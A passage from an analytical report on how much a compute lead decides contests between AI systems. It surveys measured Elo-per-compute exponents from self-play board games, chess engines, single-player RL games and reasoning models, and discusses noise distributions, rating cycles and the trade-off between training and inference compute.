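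The same reasoning applies when a prize goes to the best model, as with the government contract in Fogelson and colleagues' example. Without noise, the model with more compute wins every time, even if it is only trivially better. So a flattening curve makes a race less decisive only if the noise doesn't shrink along with the gaps in skill. The direct test is to compare pairs of systems that have the same compute ratio but very different amounts of compute. If a twofold compute lead wins 60% of contests between small systems and 52% between large ones, then r has fallen, regardless of the scale used to measure skill.

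Task-length data allow a rough version of this calculation because they include a measure of noise. METR found that a model's 50% horizon is about five times its 80% horizon, so making a task five times shorter raises the odds of success from even to 4 to 1. If tenfold compute makes the horizon five times longer, it also multiplies the odds of completing a given task by four, which gives an exponent of log₁₀ 4, or 0.60. The fivefold increase includes gains from better algorithms, so this exponent probably overstates the return to compute. If the horizon instead grows as compute to the power 0.454, the figure from Whitfill and colleagues, the exponent for the odds is 0.39.

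So far the contest is between a model and a task. It becomes a contest between two models, A and B, if both attempt the same task independently and we count only the cases where exactly one succeeds. The odds that A is the one that succeeds equal A's odds of completing the task divided by B's. The task's difficulty cancels out, leaving a ratio-form contest with r = 0.39. A model with twice the compute would win 57% of these contests, and one with ten times the compute would win 71%.

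That estimate combines noise measured on one set of models with growth measured on another, so it could easily be off by a third. It also requires the noise to be the same for weak and strong models. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, the baseline method behind METR's chart fits logistic curves with a shared slope. Sharing the slope builds in constant noise, so the fits can't be used to confirm it.

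### Normal and heavy-tailed noise

The psychologist Louis Thurstone assumed in 1927 that the noise in comparisons follows a normal distribution rather than a logistic one. *Paired Comparisons Modeling using t-Distribution with Bayesian Analysis* (2020) also describes a model based on the Cauchy distribution, whose heavy tails make extreme luck far more common. The table shows the larger developer's chance of winning under each distribution. In every case, skill is linear in log compute, and the noise is scaled so that a developer with twice the compute wins two times in three.

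| Lead in compute | Normal noise | Logistic noise (r = 1) | Cauchy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.5% |
| 2 times | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 10 times | 92.4% | 90.9% | 84.7% |
| 100 times | 99.8% | 99.0% | 91.9% |
| 1,000 times | 99.999% | 99.9% | 94.5% |

For leads of up to about two to one, the choice of noise makes no practical difference. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) prefers the logistic model to the normal one partly because it is easier to compute and gives nearly identical estimates. Stern (1990), in *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models*, shows that both belong to a family of models in which two players score points at random times and the first to reach a set total wins. A total of one point gives the logistic curve, and the curve approaches the normal one as the total rises.

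The differences appear at large leads. At a thousandfold lead, the smaller developer wins about once in 110,000 contests with normal noise, once in 1,000 with logistic noise and once in 18 with Cauchy noise. Using the logistic formula to estimate r from contests at a hundredfold lead would give 1.34 if the noise were normal and 0.53 if it were Cauchy. Neither the normal nor the Cauchy curve has a single exponent. The apparent r grows with the lead under normal noise and shrinks under Cauchy noise.

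Close matches are nearly useless for telling the curves apart. At a 1.1-fold lead, separating normal from logistic noise with reasonable confidence would take more than 20 million games, even if everything else were known. At a tenfold lead it would take about 1,400, and detecting Cauchy noise would take far fewer. But people who run tournaments and leaderboards usually want close matches, because they are the most informative about who is better, so the games that best distinguish the curves are often the scarcest.

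If nobody knows the players' skills in advance, any of the three curves can fit the results between two programs, because some skill gap will always give the observed win rate. *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking* (Yellott, 1980) is part of a line of work on when data cannot distinguish between models with different noise. A third program makes a test possible. Suppose A beats B 91% of the time, and B beats C 91% of the time. A should then beat C about 99.0% of the time if the noise is logistic, 99.6% if it is normal and 95% if it is Cauchy. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) develops formal tests of whether a set of comparisons fits an assumed noise distribution.

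Heavy tails deserve more attention in a race than in a board game. A finished Hex program rarely plays far above or below its usual strength, but a developer can lose its best researchers or discover a serious flaw in its main system. If the leader has a 5% chance of a failure that takes it out of the race, it can't win more than 95% of the time, however much compute it has.

### Skill in more than one dimension

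A single skill score can also fail because systems are good at different things. In the extreme case, results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If all three play equally often, they get identical Elo ratings, and Elo predicts 50% for every match. Their ratings would form a flat line when plotted against compute, suggesting an r of zero, even though every pairing has a clear favourite.

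*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows that Elo can go wrong even when there is no cycle in who beats whom. Elo assumes that A's log-odds of beating C equal A's log-odds of beating B plus B's log-odds of beating C. Suppose that player 1 beats both of the others 55% of the time, while player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. Player 1 is best, but Elo ranks player 2 first because player 2 collects more points by beating player 3 so often. Elo gives player 1 only a 39% chance of beating player 2, when the true chance is 55%.

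To fix this, Bertrand and colleagues give each player a second number. When the players can be ranked, the first number measures strength and the second measures what they call consistency, meaning how reliably a player beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. The log-odds of a win are the gap in strength multiplied by both players' consistencies. This report's θ and r then differ from pair to pair. A contest between two consistent developers would be more decisive than one between two inconsistent developers with the same compute. The formula can also describe results whose main pattern is a cycle, but the two numbers then no longer produce a ranking.

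Applied to 4.7 million chess games from the website Lichess, the method gave a fully consistent order among players who had met often enough for reliable estimates. In 1.7 million games of StarCraft II, a strategy video game, the order was also mostly consistent, but less so than in chess, even among pairs who had played more than 200 times. Games therefore differ in how strong their cycles are, and a game with weak cycles can still have a usable Elo slope.

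How much a cycle matters depends on r. Suppose C's style gives it a 70% chance of beating A when their compute is equal, and extra compute multiplies the odds in the usual way. If r is 1, A needs 2.3 times C's compute for an even chance. If r is 0.25, it needs about 30 times as much. The less decisive compute is, the more easily a developer can make up for having less by being good at what its rival does badly.

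## Measured exponents in game-playing agents trained by self-play

Board games are unusually good for measuring r because researchers can train hundreds of small programs on known compute budgets and play them against one another as often as they like. The two main studies, from 2021 and 2022, found exponents that differ by more than a factor of two. Both used networks that were small even for their time, so the exponents describe small games and are not estimates for modern AI systems.

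### Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped grid, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Jones chose the game because its rules are simple and he could make it harder by enlarging the board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from three by three to nine by nine, varying the network's depth and width and the length of the training run. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved copies of each model during training, which gave him 2,800 snapshots trained with widely differing amounts of compute.

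Each snapshot played 1,024 games against every other snapshot for its board size, half as black and half as white, making about 700 million games in total. Training and evaluation together took around 600 hours on graphics cards. The fastest agent reached perfect play on the largest board in just under three hours on one card.

For each board size, Jones took the best rating at every level of compute. The curve starts flat, while agents play no better than chance, then climbs in a nearly straight line and flattens at perfect play. His formula for the climb is

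Elo = 510 × log₁₀(compute) − 430 × (board size) − 4,400

Enlarging the board by one row and one column lowers an agent's Elo rating by 430 points, and the agent needs about seven times the compute to regain them. The slope of 510 points per tenfold increase in compute, which Jones rounds to 500, gives an r of about 1.25. At that slope, a program needs only 1.74 times its opponent's compute to win two games in three, so Jones's figure of twice the compute is a loose rounding.

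Jones reports the same slope at every board size, but his formula allows only one slope for all seven sizes. His better evidence is that curves fitted to small boards predicted the results on larger boards well, and the error shrank as he added boards to the fit. But the smallest boards provide little evidence about the slope because they cover such a narrow range. According to his fitted parameters, going from random to perfect play on a three-by-three board adds about 240 Elo points and takes a threefold increase in compute, compared with about 1,860 points and a 4,500-fold increase on a nine-by-nine board.

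Jones worried that rock-paper-scissors cycles might have distorted the ratings, so he rated every agent again using only games against a single top-rated agent, 64,000 games each. The slope rose to 600, which gives an r of 1.5 and a 74% win rate for doubled compute, up from 70%. He concluded that cycles weren't responsible for the pattern, and the shape of the curves supports him. But changing the opponents changed r by almost a fifth. Noise with thinner tails than the logistic curve could explain the steeper slope, since many of these matches were lopsided. The second set of ratings is also less reliable, because an agent 2,000 points behind should win about one game in 100,000 and might well win none of its 64,000.

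### Connect Four and Pentago

A year later, Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero agents on two other games. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four of their own. In Pentago, they place marbles on a six-by-six board, rotate one quarter of the board after each placement, and try to line up five. A Connect Four player has at most seven moves to choose from, while a Pentago player can have up to 288. Connect Four games last about 25 moves on average, compared with 17 for Pentago.

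Neumann and Gros kept the depth of their networks fixed and varied the width from 4 to 256 neurons per layer. They repeated each training run with six random seeds, the starting numbers for a run's random choices. This gave them 1,326 agents for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago. They left most settings at the values suggested in the example code of OpenSpiel, a public software library, because they wanted a general result that didn't depend on careful tuning.

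"Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model" measured one exponent for network size and another for compute. For the size exponent, every network trained for 10,000 steps, by which point more training added little. Playing strength was proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago, so a network with twice the parameters won about 65% of the points against the smaller one. This comparison doesn't account for the fact that a larger network needs more compute to train for the same number of steps.

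With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a large network briefly or a small one for longer, and the compute exponent accounts for this trade-off. Among the strongest agents at each budget, playing strength was proportional to compute raised to the power 0.55 in both games. An agent with twice the compute of its opponent had an expected score of 59%.

The two exponents determine how a developer should divide additional compute between network size and self-play. If the best network size grows as compute to the power q, then strength grows as compute to the power 0.88 × q. That power must equal 0.55, so q is about 0.62. The best networks at each level of compute closely followed this prediction. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore train a network about four times as large on about 2.4 times as much self-play. The developer should also stop training while the network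 is still improving, because by then a larger network would make better use of the remaining compute.

The compute exponent is the relevant one for a race between developers, because their budgets limit compute, not parameters. Using the parameter exponent (0.88) instead of the compute exponent (0.55) would seriously understate the compute lead needed to win nine times in ten, giving 12-fold instead of 54-fold.

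Neumann and Gros left out the compute used to update the network and assumed that the program always simulated 300 lines of play before a move, although it needs fewer near the end of a game. Neither simplification should affect the exponent much, because an error that multiplies every compute budget by the same factor shifts the line sideways on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. The slope would change only if that factor varied with the budget.

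They also checked whether their ratings depended on agents playing only similar agents. They took a program that solves Connect Four exactly, weakened it by varying amounts, and rated each agent only on its games against these versions. The size exponent was almost the same. They put more weight on the existence of a power law than on the exact value of its exponent. Better training settings had already led researchers to revise the exponents that Kaplan and colleagues found for language models, and better settings for AlphaZero might change these exponents too.

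An earlier experiment tests the ratio form more directly. Neumann and Gros (2021), in *Investment vs. reward in a competitive knapsack problem*, had two networks take turns choosing items from a shared pool. Each had a weight limit, and the one with the more valuable collection won. For every pairing of network sizes, a network with N_A hidden neurons beat one with N_B with probability close to N_A / (N_A + N_B), which is the ratio form with an exponent of 1.

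That exponent of 1 is for neurons, not parameters or compute. Each network had two hidden layers of equal width, so doubling the neurons nearly quadruples the parameters once the layers are wide. For the wider networks, an exponent of 1 in neurons is therefore closer to 0.5 in parameters.

### Fitting only the best agents

The compute exponents for Hex, Connect Four and Pentago come from the frontier, the best agents at each level of compute. A single training run climbs steeply to the frontier, then levels off as larger networks overtake it. A developer that can't change its network size would therefore see a larger r than the frontier's while its budget was too small for that network, and a smaller r once the budget was too large.

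Even well-funded developers don't always choose the best network size. Neumann and Gros's trend, extended to the Go and chess programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, suggests that those networks could have been up to 100 times too small for the compute used to train them. They caution that the trend may not apply to such different games and networks. But the published training curves for both programs have long stretches with very little improvement, as one would expect if the networks were too small.

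Selecting the best agents also selects for luck, which raises the whole line but changes the slope only if the amount of luck varies with the budget. Suppose the ratings of identical training runs have a standard deviation of 50 points, and a study has six runs at its smallest budget but only two at its largest. The best of six is typically about 63 points above average, and the best of two about 28. If the budgets span four orders of magnitude, this difference lowers the slope by about 9 points per tenfold increase in budget, or 4% of the slope for Connect Four.

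Neumann and Gros tested for the effect of lucky runs by averaging the ratings over all six seeds before finding the frontier. The exponent barely changed, so lucky runs don't explain their result. Jones, who spread his Hex runs over many network shapes, describes no similar test.

A frontier can also hide failures, because it can never slope downwards. An agent is on the frontier only if no agent with the same or less compute has a higher rating. If large networks train badly, they don't appear on it, and smaller networks appear instead.

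### Oware and Checkers

In an appendix to their 2022 paper, Neumann and Gros report exponents of 0.75 for network size and 0.37 for compute in Oware, a game in which players sow seeds around a ring of pits and capture their opponent's seeds. Neither exponent is very reliable. The size exponent was still rising when training ended, and the largest networks played worse than medium-sized ones. None of these large networks reached the frontier of playing strength for a given amount of compute, so the frontier at larger budgets consisted of networks that were too small for those budgets. The compute exponent is therefore probably lower than it would have been if the large networks had trained successfully.

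Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained new agents on Oware and Checkers. In both games, ratings followed a power law as networks grew, then abruptly began to fall. In Oware, the fall can't be due to a limit on how well the game can be played, because agents with different training settings reached higher ratings.

They base their explanation on how the games end. In Connect Four and Pentago, the board fills up and the number of possible positions keeps growing. In Oware and Checkers, players remove pieces, so many different games end in the same few nearly empty positions. AlphaZero agents learn common positions best, and a large network has room to learn both the openings and these late positions. In Oware, large networks predicted the results of late positions better than small ones, but they were worse at openings, where good judgment matters far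 more. The largest network first learned the openings and then partly forgot them.

Neumann and Gros hypothesize that the forgetting happens because the values of opening positions change as the agents improve, so the network has to keep relearning them, while the value of a nearly finished game depends little on who is playing. Their evidence is clearer in Oware than in Checkers. They don't give a new compute exponent for either game.

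Where ratings fall as networks grow, the local size exponent is negative, and the larger network is more likely to lose than win. The compute exponent needn't be negative too, since a developer that notices the problem can go back to a smaller network. The developer would then get little or no advantage from its extra compute until it found a better way to train.

In the 2024 paper, Neumann and Gros also varied AlphaZero's temperature, a setting that controls how often an agent plays a move other than the one its search favours. Higher temperatures gave smaller size exponents in Connect Four, which affects how to read every exponent in this section. At a temperature of zero, two agents would play the same game every time. Neumann and Gros used 0.25 for the matches in their 2022 study, which kept repeated games to about 5% or less.

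The exponent changed even at temperatures too low to make agents miss the best move more often. Neumann and Gros attribute this to a change in which positions came up. Whatever the cause, the experimenters partly chose how much luck the matches involved, so r depends on the match conditions as well as the agents.

### Other games and newer results

Neumann and Gros inferred an exponent of about 0.5 for simulated football from a plot in a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues, in which humanoid agents learned to control their bodies and play as a team. The plot shows Elo ratings against frames of experience, so the exponent measures returns to data. For a network of fixed size, compute grows in proportion to the number of frames. But a developer with more compute would usually enlarge the network too, and the exponent doesn't include the effect of doing so.

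Fogelson and colleagues cite work by Thompson and others showing that the ratings of larger, historical chess and Go programs also rise with the logarithm of compute. These programs include both neural networks and older kinds of system, so their algorithms improved as their compute grew. A slope fitted to their ratings would therefore include some of the gains from better algorithms and overstate the effect of compute.

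Recent self-play research has added little to this evidence. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program that learned chess from scratch in two and a half days on eight graphics processors. With 100,000 searches per move, it reached a rating of 3,251 against a ladder of opponents based on the chess engine Stockfish. One final rating isn't enough to estimate the slope of rating against training compute, and the paper leaves larger models for future work.

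The best new measurements come from agents that play alone. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Google DeepMind researchers trained agents on Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a survival and exploration game. They set aside 1,024 levels of each game and treated each level as a match between two agents, won by the one with the higher score. Each tenfold increase in compute raised Elo ratings by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, so the exponent r is 0.60 for Starpilot and 0.56 for Craftax.

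The researchers fitted their lines to budgets from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP and, unlike in the earlier studies, tested them on larger training runs. At 10^18 FLOP, the predictions were about 40 Elo points too high in Starpilot and about 40 too low in Craftax. At 10^19, they were about 80 points too high in both games. Between 10^18 and 10^19, agents with the recommended network size gained 210 points in Starpilot but only 123 in Craftax. The local exponent for that step in Craftax is about 0.31, little more than half the fitted value.

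The shortfall could mean that the curves had begun to bend, or that the largest runs used poor settings because the researchers had extrapolated network size, batch size and learning rate from much smaller runs. One step in each of two games is too little evidence to tell which.

Craftax also shows that a straight line can hide uneven progress. A larger network beat a smaller one at 10^14 FLOP, fell behind it at three times that budget, and led again by 10^15. The researchers think the agents were switching from fighting enemies to finding their way into a dungeon. An agent could forget the old skill as it learned the new one, so it didn't need a bigger network, and the smaller one could practise more on the same budget. The researchers doubt that a single scaling law holds for every environment.

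The table collects the measured exponents. In games with draws, the last column gives the expected score.

| Game | Resource | Elo points per tenfold increase | r | Win rate with twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | training compute | about 500 | 1.25 | 70% |
| Hex, rated against one top agent | training compute | 600 | 1.5 | 74% |
| Connect Four | training compute | 220 | 0.55 | 59% |
| Pentago | training compute | 220 | 0.55 | 59% |
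| Oware (large networks failed) | training compute | 148 | 0.37 | 56% |
| Starpilot (single-player) | training compute | 241 | 0.60 | 60% |
| Craftax (single-player) | training compute | 224 | 0.56 | 60% |
| Simulated football | frames of experience | about 200 | 0.5 | 59% |
| Connect Four | parameters | 352 | 0.88 | 65% |
| Pentago | parameters | 348 | 0.87 | 65% |
| Oware | parameters | 300 | 0.75 | 63% |
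| Knapsack game | hidden neurons | 400 | 1 | 67% |

In the model where the highest random number wins, Elo rises by 400 points for each tenfold increase in compute. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, uses this slope as a baseline for comparing extra compute with repeated independent attempts. Among the games with a compute exponent, only Hex has a steeper slope. In the others, ten times the compute raised Elo by less than ten times as many independent attempts would.

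Four games are too few to show that the cluster of compute exponents between 0.55 and 0.60 reflects a typical value rather than a coincidence. Luck also enters these games in different ways. A Connect Four match depends on the randomness in the agents' moves, while a Starpilot comparison also depends on which agent happens to suit a particular level.

### Why the slope is steeper in Hex

Neumann and Gros say it is unclear why Hex differs from their own games, but suggest that the cause may be the games or the shapes of the networks. Jones let his networks grow both deeper and wider, while Neumann and Gros only let theirs grow wider. If large networks benefit from extra layers, limiting depth would reduce playing strength most at the largest compute budgets and flatten the line.

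If the difference comes from the games themselves, it is hard to say which feature is responsible. The number of available moves doesn't seem to matter much, because Connect Four and Pentago have nearly identical exponents even though a Pentago player can have about 40 times as many moves to choose from. The length of the game doesn't seem to matter much either. Moving first is an advantage in all three games, so it doesn't set Hex apart. But Hex, unlike the other two, has no draws, and draws can lower a measured exponent.

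The researchers also trained and tested their agents differently. Jones wrote his own version of AlphaZero and adjusted it for small boards, while Neumann and Gros mostly kept the suggested settings. His program also searched far less before each move, with a search tree of 64 positions against their 300 simulations. Better settings would raise r only if they helped large budgets more than small ones. A change that makes learning twice as efficient at every budget shifts the line sideways without making it steeper.

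The choice of batch size (the number of examples the network learns from at once) can lower a measured exponent. In the DeepMind study, the best batch size grew about 2.5-fold for every tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and 1.8-fold in Craftax, so a batch size that suits a small run would be too small for a large one. Jones used one batch size for all his runs, as did Neumann and Gros, so both studies may have measured lower exponents than the best training would give. That doesn't explain why the exponent for Hex was higher, unless Jones's much larger batches happened to suit his biggest runs better.

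The Connect Four and Pentago agents used the same code and had the same exponent, so the training set-up is at least as plausible a cause of that exponent as the choice of game. Training agents on Hex and Connect Four with the same code, network shapes and match conditions would distinguish between the two explanations, but no one seems to have published that comparison.

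## Returns to compute spent during play or while answering

The board-game exponents for training compute come from matches in which both players searched equally hard before each move. But a system can also use compute while playing or answering, which AI developers call inference compute. A chess program can examine more positions before it moves, and a language model can write out more reasoning before it replies. Inference compute has its own scaling slope, and therefore its own exponent.

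### Trading training for search in Hex

Jones measured how training compute and search compute substitute for each other. He varied the search trees of a selection of agents trained on the nine-by-nine Hex board from 1 position to 512, instead of the usual 64. Each agent's rating followed an S-shaped curve as its search grew. He then worked out the smallest combinations of training and search that reached a given rating. To reach the same rating, an agent with ten times the training compute needed only about a fifteenth of the search, until the tree had shrunk to a single position.

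Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. His explanation is that search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play in every position that might arise.

The trade-off also gives an exponent for search. If fifteen times the search is worth as much as ten times the training, and tenfold training adds about 500 Elo points, then tenfold search adds about 425. That makes r about 1.06 for search, against 1.25 for training. On the steep part of both curves, the odds in A's favour are

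(A's training / B's training)^1.25 × (A's search / B's search)^1.06

By this formula, an agent with half its opponent's training compute and twice its search wins about 47% of games.

### The long record of computer chess

The longest record of returns to compute during play comes from chess. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collected the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and the number of positions each examined per second. The ratings come from games against people up to 2006 and from the World Computer Chess Championship after that. Across 31 programs, each tenfold increase in positions per second was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, so r is about 0.6. For Go, the gain was 246 Elo points per tenfold increase in operations per second, based on 104 data points. The engineers behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat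 world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, planned its hardware on an estimate of 200 Elo points per tenfold increase.

Computing power accounts for 88% of the variation in the chess ratings and 49% in the Go ratings. Thompson and colleagues say that their measure of computing power implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use it, so neither figure is hardware's share of the progress.

Better programs can make the slope too steep, but they can also flatten it by making it possible to win with weaker machines, as happened in chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, while Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, examines about 71 million on a good home processor from 2021. Yet with only about a quarter of a second per move on that processor, Stockfish reaches a rating of 3,302, several hundred points above Kasparov's.

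The cleaner experiment keeps one program and changes only how much it searches. Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, did this with Stockfish 8, repeatedly halving its thinking time and playing each version against the next. Over twelve halvings, from 17.5 million positions per move to about 4,300, the rating fell by 1,399 points. On average, that gives an r of almost 1, but the curve is far from straight. The first halving lowered the rating by 14 points and the last by 335. Some steps are noisy because Hippke played only 100 games for them, but the bend is much too large to be noise. Draws between strong programs may account for part of the bend.

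How soon returns diminish depends on the program. In a similar experiment with Houdini 3, a program from 2013, the gain per doubling didn't drop below 70 points until about 4 million positions per move, compared with about 1 million for Stockfish 8.

A 2026 measurement shows the same bend in a program that learned by self-play. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* rates its final network at 1,658 with no search and 2,456 with 100 searches per move. The next three tenfold increases in searches added 469, 189 and 137 points. Some of the flattening may come from how the program searched. At the two largest budgets, it explored 4 and then 16 lines of play at once, so it chose some lines before it had the results of others.

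| Program and range of search | Elo points per tenfold increase | r |
|---|---|---|
| Hex agents (implied by the trade-off with training) | about 425 | 1.06 |
| Stockfish 8, 4,300 to 68,000 positions per move | 747 | 1.87 |
| Stockfish 8, 68,000 to 1.1 million | 335 | 0.84 |
| Stockfish 8, 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 81 | 0.20 |
| Self-play program, 100 to 1,000 searches | 469 | 1.17 |
| Self-play program, 1,000 to 10,000 | 189 | 0.47 |
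| Self-play program, 10,000 to 100,000 | 137 | 0.34 |
| Historical chess programs, 1957 to 2019 | 242 | 0.60 |
| Historical Go programs | 246 | 0.62 |

With a spread this wide, a single exponent for search is of little use without a range. Stockfish's developers nonetheless publish a rule with a constant slope, equivalent to 329 points per tenfold increase in speed. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of ways to measure research productivity, uses that rule to convert improvements in the program into equivalent compute. Under the rule, a 100-point improvement is equivalent to doubling the compute. At the top of Hippke's curve, where a doubling adds only about 24 points, the same improvement would be equivalent to 17 times the compute.

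### Separating hardware from better programs

Hippke also tried to estimate how much of the progress in chess came from hardware and how much from programs. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) estimated that Stockfish 8 could have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 home computer, three years before Deep Blue did. On that estimate, better programs had improved play as much as 100 to 1,000 times the compute would have. The 2021 experiment used speeds measured on old processors and moved the date to 1997. The programs people had on their home computers didn't reach Kasparov's level until about 2006.

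*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* offers the most direct comparison of hardware and software gains. Between 2013 and 2021, a good home processor became about 8 times faster at running Stockfish. Stockfish itself also improved, and the 2013 version needed 32 times the compute to match the 2021 version. Hardware therefore contributed three of the eight doublings in effective compute, or 38%, and better programming contributed the other five.

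Hippke reports a share of 30% to 50% for hardware, calculated by dividing the 189 points that the old version gained from eightfold compute by the rating gap between the two versions. That gap is 379 points on an independent rating list and 631 in Stockfish's own tests. Because it covers only the improvement in the program, the 189 points are between 23% and 33% of the combined gains from hardware and software. All of these games lasted at most 30 seconds, so the split might differ at tournament speeds.

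The 189 points also give the 2013 version a slope that excludes the effect of better programming, 209 points per tenfold increase in compute. That is an r of 0.52, not far below the historical figure of 0.6. The two figures could easily be close by luck, given how much the slope varies along Hippke's other curve.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers first pre-train them to predict text, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. When OpenAI launched o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published two charts showing how the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose with compute spent on training and with compute spent while answering.

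In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compares how scores rise with inference compute and with reinforcement learning compute. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. On a logarithmic compute scale, the slope for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take a 10,000-fold increase.

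Ord checks this in two ways. The first uses OpenAI's chart for a later model, o3, whose AIME score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. The second compares how many tokens models need to reach the same score. OpenAI said it had trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1, and o3 matched o1's scores with about a third as many tokens. This fits Ord's rule, since a third is roughly one over the square root of ten. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on two other tests, which also fits, but only if GPT-5 had ten times the reinforcement learning of o3, a figure OpenAI hasn't published.

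Test scores convert into exponents in the same way as the task lengths in METR's data. A rise from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 16. That rise takes a hundredfold increase in inference compute, which gives an r of 0.60. For reinforcement learning, r is 0.30, or 0.33 from the o3 chart. These values probably understate how decisive compute is on any one problem, because a test mixes easy and hard problems, so the average score rises more gradually than the chance of solving a particular problem.

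Ord then estimates that matching a hundredfold increase in pre-training, about the size of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. This relies on a doubtful claim that a hundredfold increase in training is worth about a thousandfold increase in inference, for which he cites Jones and a 2023 estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson. Jones's factor of 15 for each tenfold increase in training compounds to only 225 for a hundredfold increase. Using 225 instead of 1,000 reduces the millionfold increase to about 50,000-fold. Neither number is secure, since Jones's figure comes from small networks playing Hex.

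The main reply is Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). Epoch AI accepts that extra inference is often the more efficient use of compute for problems a model can already solve with enough thinking, but objects that Ord read his slopes off a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. Ord did find a version of the o1 chart with relative numbers, which confirms the hundredfold range, but the points are still few and from one company.

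Epoch AI also points to a study in which one reinforcement-learning method had more than twice the slope of another on comparable tests. The study used far less compute than o1 or o3. Still, doubling the slope would let reinforcement learning match inference, so Ord's ratio may describe only OpenAI's methods in 2024 and 2025.

The gains from training compute depend partly on how much compute is spent while answering. Ord argues that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from teaching a model to use longer chains of thought, about 30 times longer in one example from Anthropic's models. If so, a developer that pays for the training but not for the longer answers would get only a small part of the gain. Epoch AI broadly agrees, but adds that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics,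 a score of 27% took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December.

### Codeforces and the guesses behind it

Competitive programming could give a better estimate, because the website Codeforces rates contestants much as chess federations rate players. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* reports that o1-preview, o1 and o3 each scored about one standard deviation of the human range above the previous model. If each model used ten times as much compute as the previous one, a tenfold increase raises the score by about one standard deviation.

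OpenAI's statement supports the tenfold step from o1 to o3. The step from o1-preview to o1 is a guess that Redwood Research calls plausible. Both steps refer to effective compute in reinforcement learning, so they may include better methods and data. The post describes no adjustment for each model's thinking time, so some of the gain could come from inference compute.

It also gives no ratings, which are needed to convert a standard deviation into r. If a standard deviation were 300 Elo points, r would be 0.75, and at 400 points it would be 1. Both values are well above the 0.30 from Ord's charts, but too much of the calculation is guesswork for the difference to count against him.

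### One budget, several exponents

A developer chooses how to divide its compute between training and use. Suppose strength is proportional to

T^a × S^b

where T is training compute, S is the compute spent on each answer, and a and b are their exponents. The best division gives training a share a/(a + b) of the total and gives the rest to answering. Both amounts then grow in proportion to the budget, so if two rivals answer the same number of questions, the exponent for their total compute is a + b.

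In Hex, the exponents for training and search add up to 2.31. A developer with twice its rival's total compute would therefore have 5 to 1 odds of winning, compared with 2.4 to 1 from the training exponent alone. Published training exponents assume equal search on both sides, so they understate the advantage of a developer that can use more compute than its rival for both training and search.

The advantage shrinks if the richer developer can't divide its compute freely. Suppose both developers start from the best division, and one then doubles its budget. If it can divide the increase freely, the doubling implies an r of 2.3. If a legal limit on training runs forces it to spend the whole increase on search, its odds are 3.4 to 1, which implies an r of 1.8. If it can spend the increase only on training, its odds are 3.7 to 1, which implies an r of 1.9.

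The number of users matters too. If the developer with twice the compute also has to answer twice as many questions, it can't use more search per answer than its rival, and r falls back to 1.25. A government that wants only a few very good answers can use more search on each. If two Hex programs are equally strong, but one has ten times the training and the other has fifteen times the search, the second uses less compute overall only if the first's total compute for play is below about 6% of its training compute. Ord notes that the leading AI companies already spend more on running their models than on training them, so this saving is not available to them.

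All of this assumes that both slopes are constant, which the chess results contradict. Once a program searches 10,000 positions per move, b may be only 0.34, and more search adds little to the total exponent.

Even the slope for training compute can change sharply while each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improves skill by the same amount. Ord supposes that the tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from o1 to o3 raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the compute used for pre-training. If r is 0.30 for reinforcement learning compute, that increase doubles the odds with only 9% more total compute, so a plot of skill against total training compute would give an r of about 8. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, a point that a chart from xAI suggests Grok 4 had reached by July 2025, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.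 The measured r would then be about 0.4.

Training and use overlap, since developers can run a model to produce training data for the next one. AlphaZero does this in every game it plays against itself, because its network learns to imitate the results of its own search. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effects of inference scaling depend heavily on whether the extra compute serves customers or goes back into training inside the company. In the second case, a developer's spending on inference this year would also make it harder for rivals to compete next year, and an exponent measured on a single generation of models would not capture this later effect.

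## Estimating the slope for language models from chatbot leaderboards

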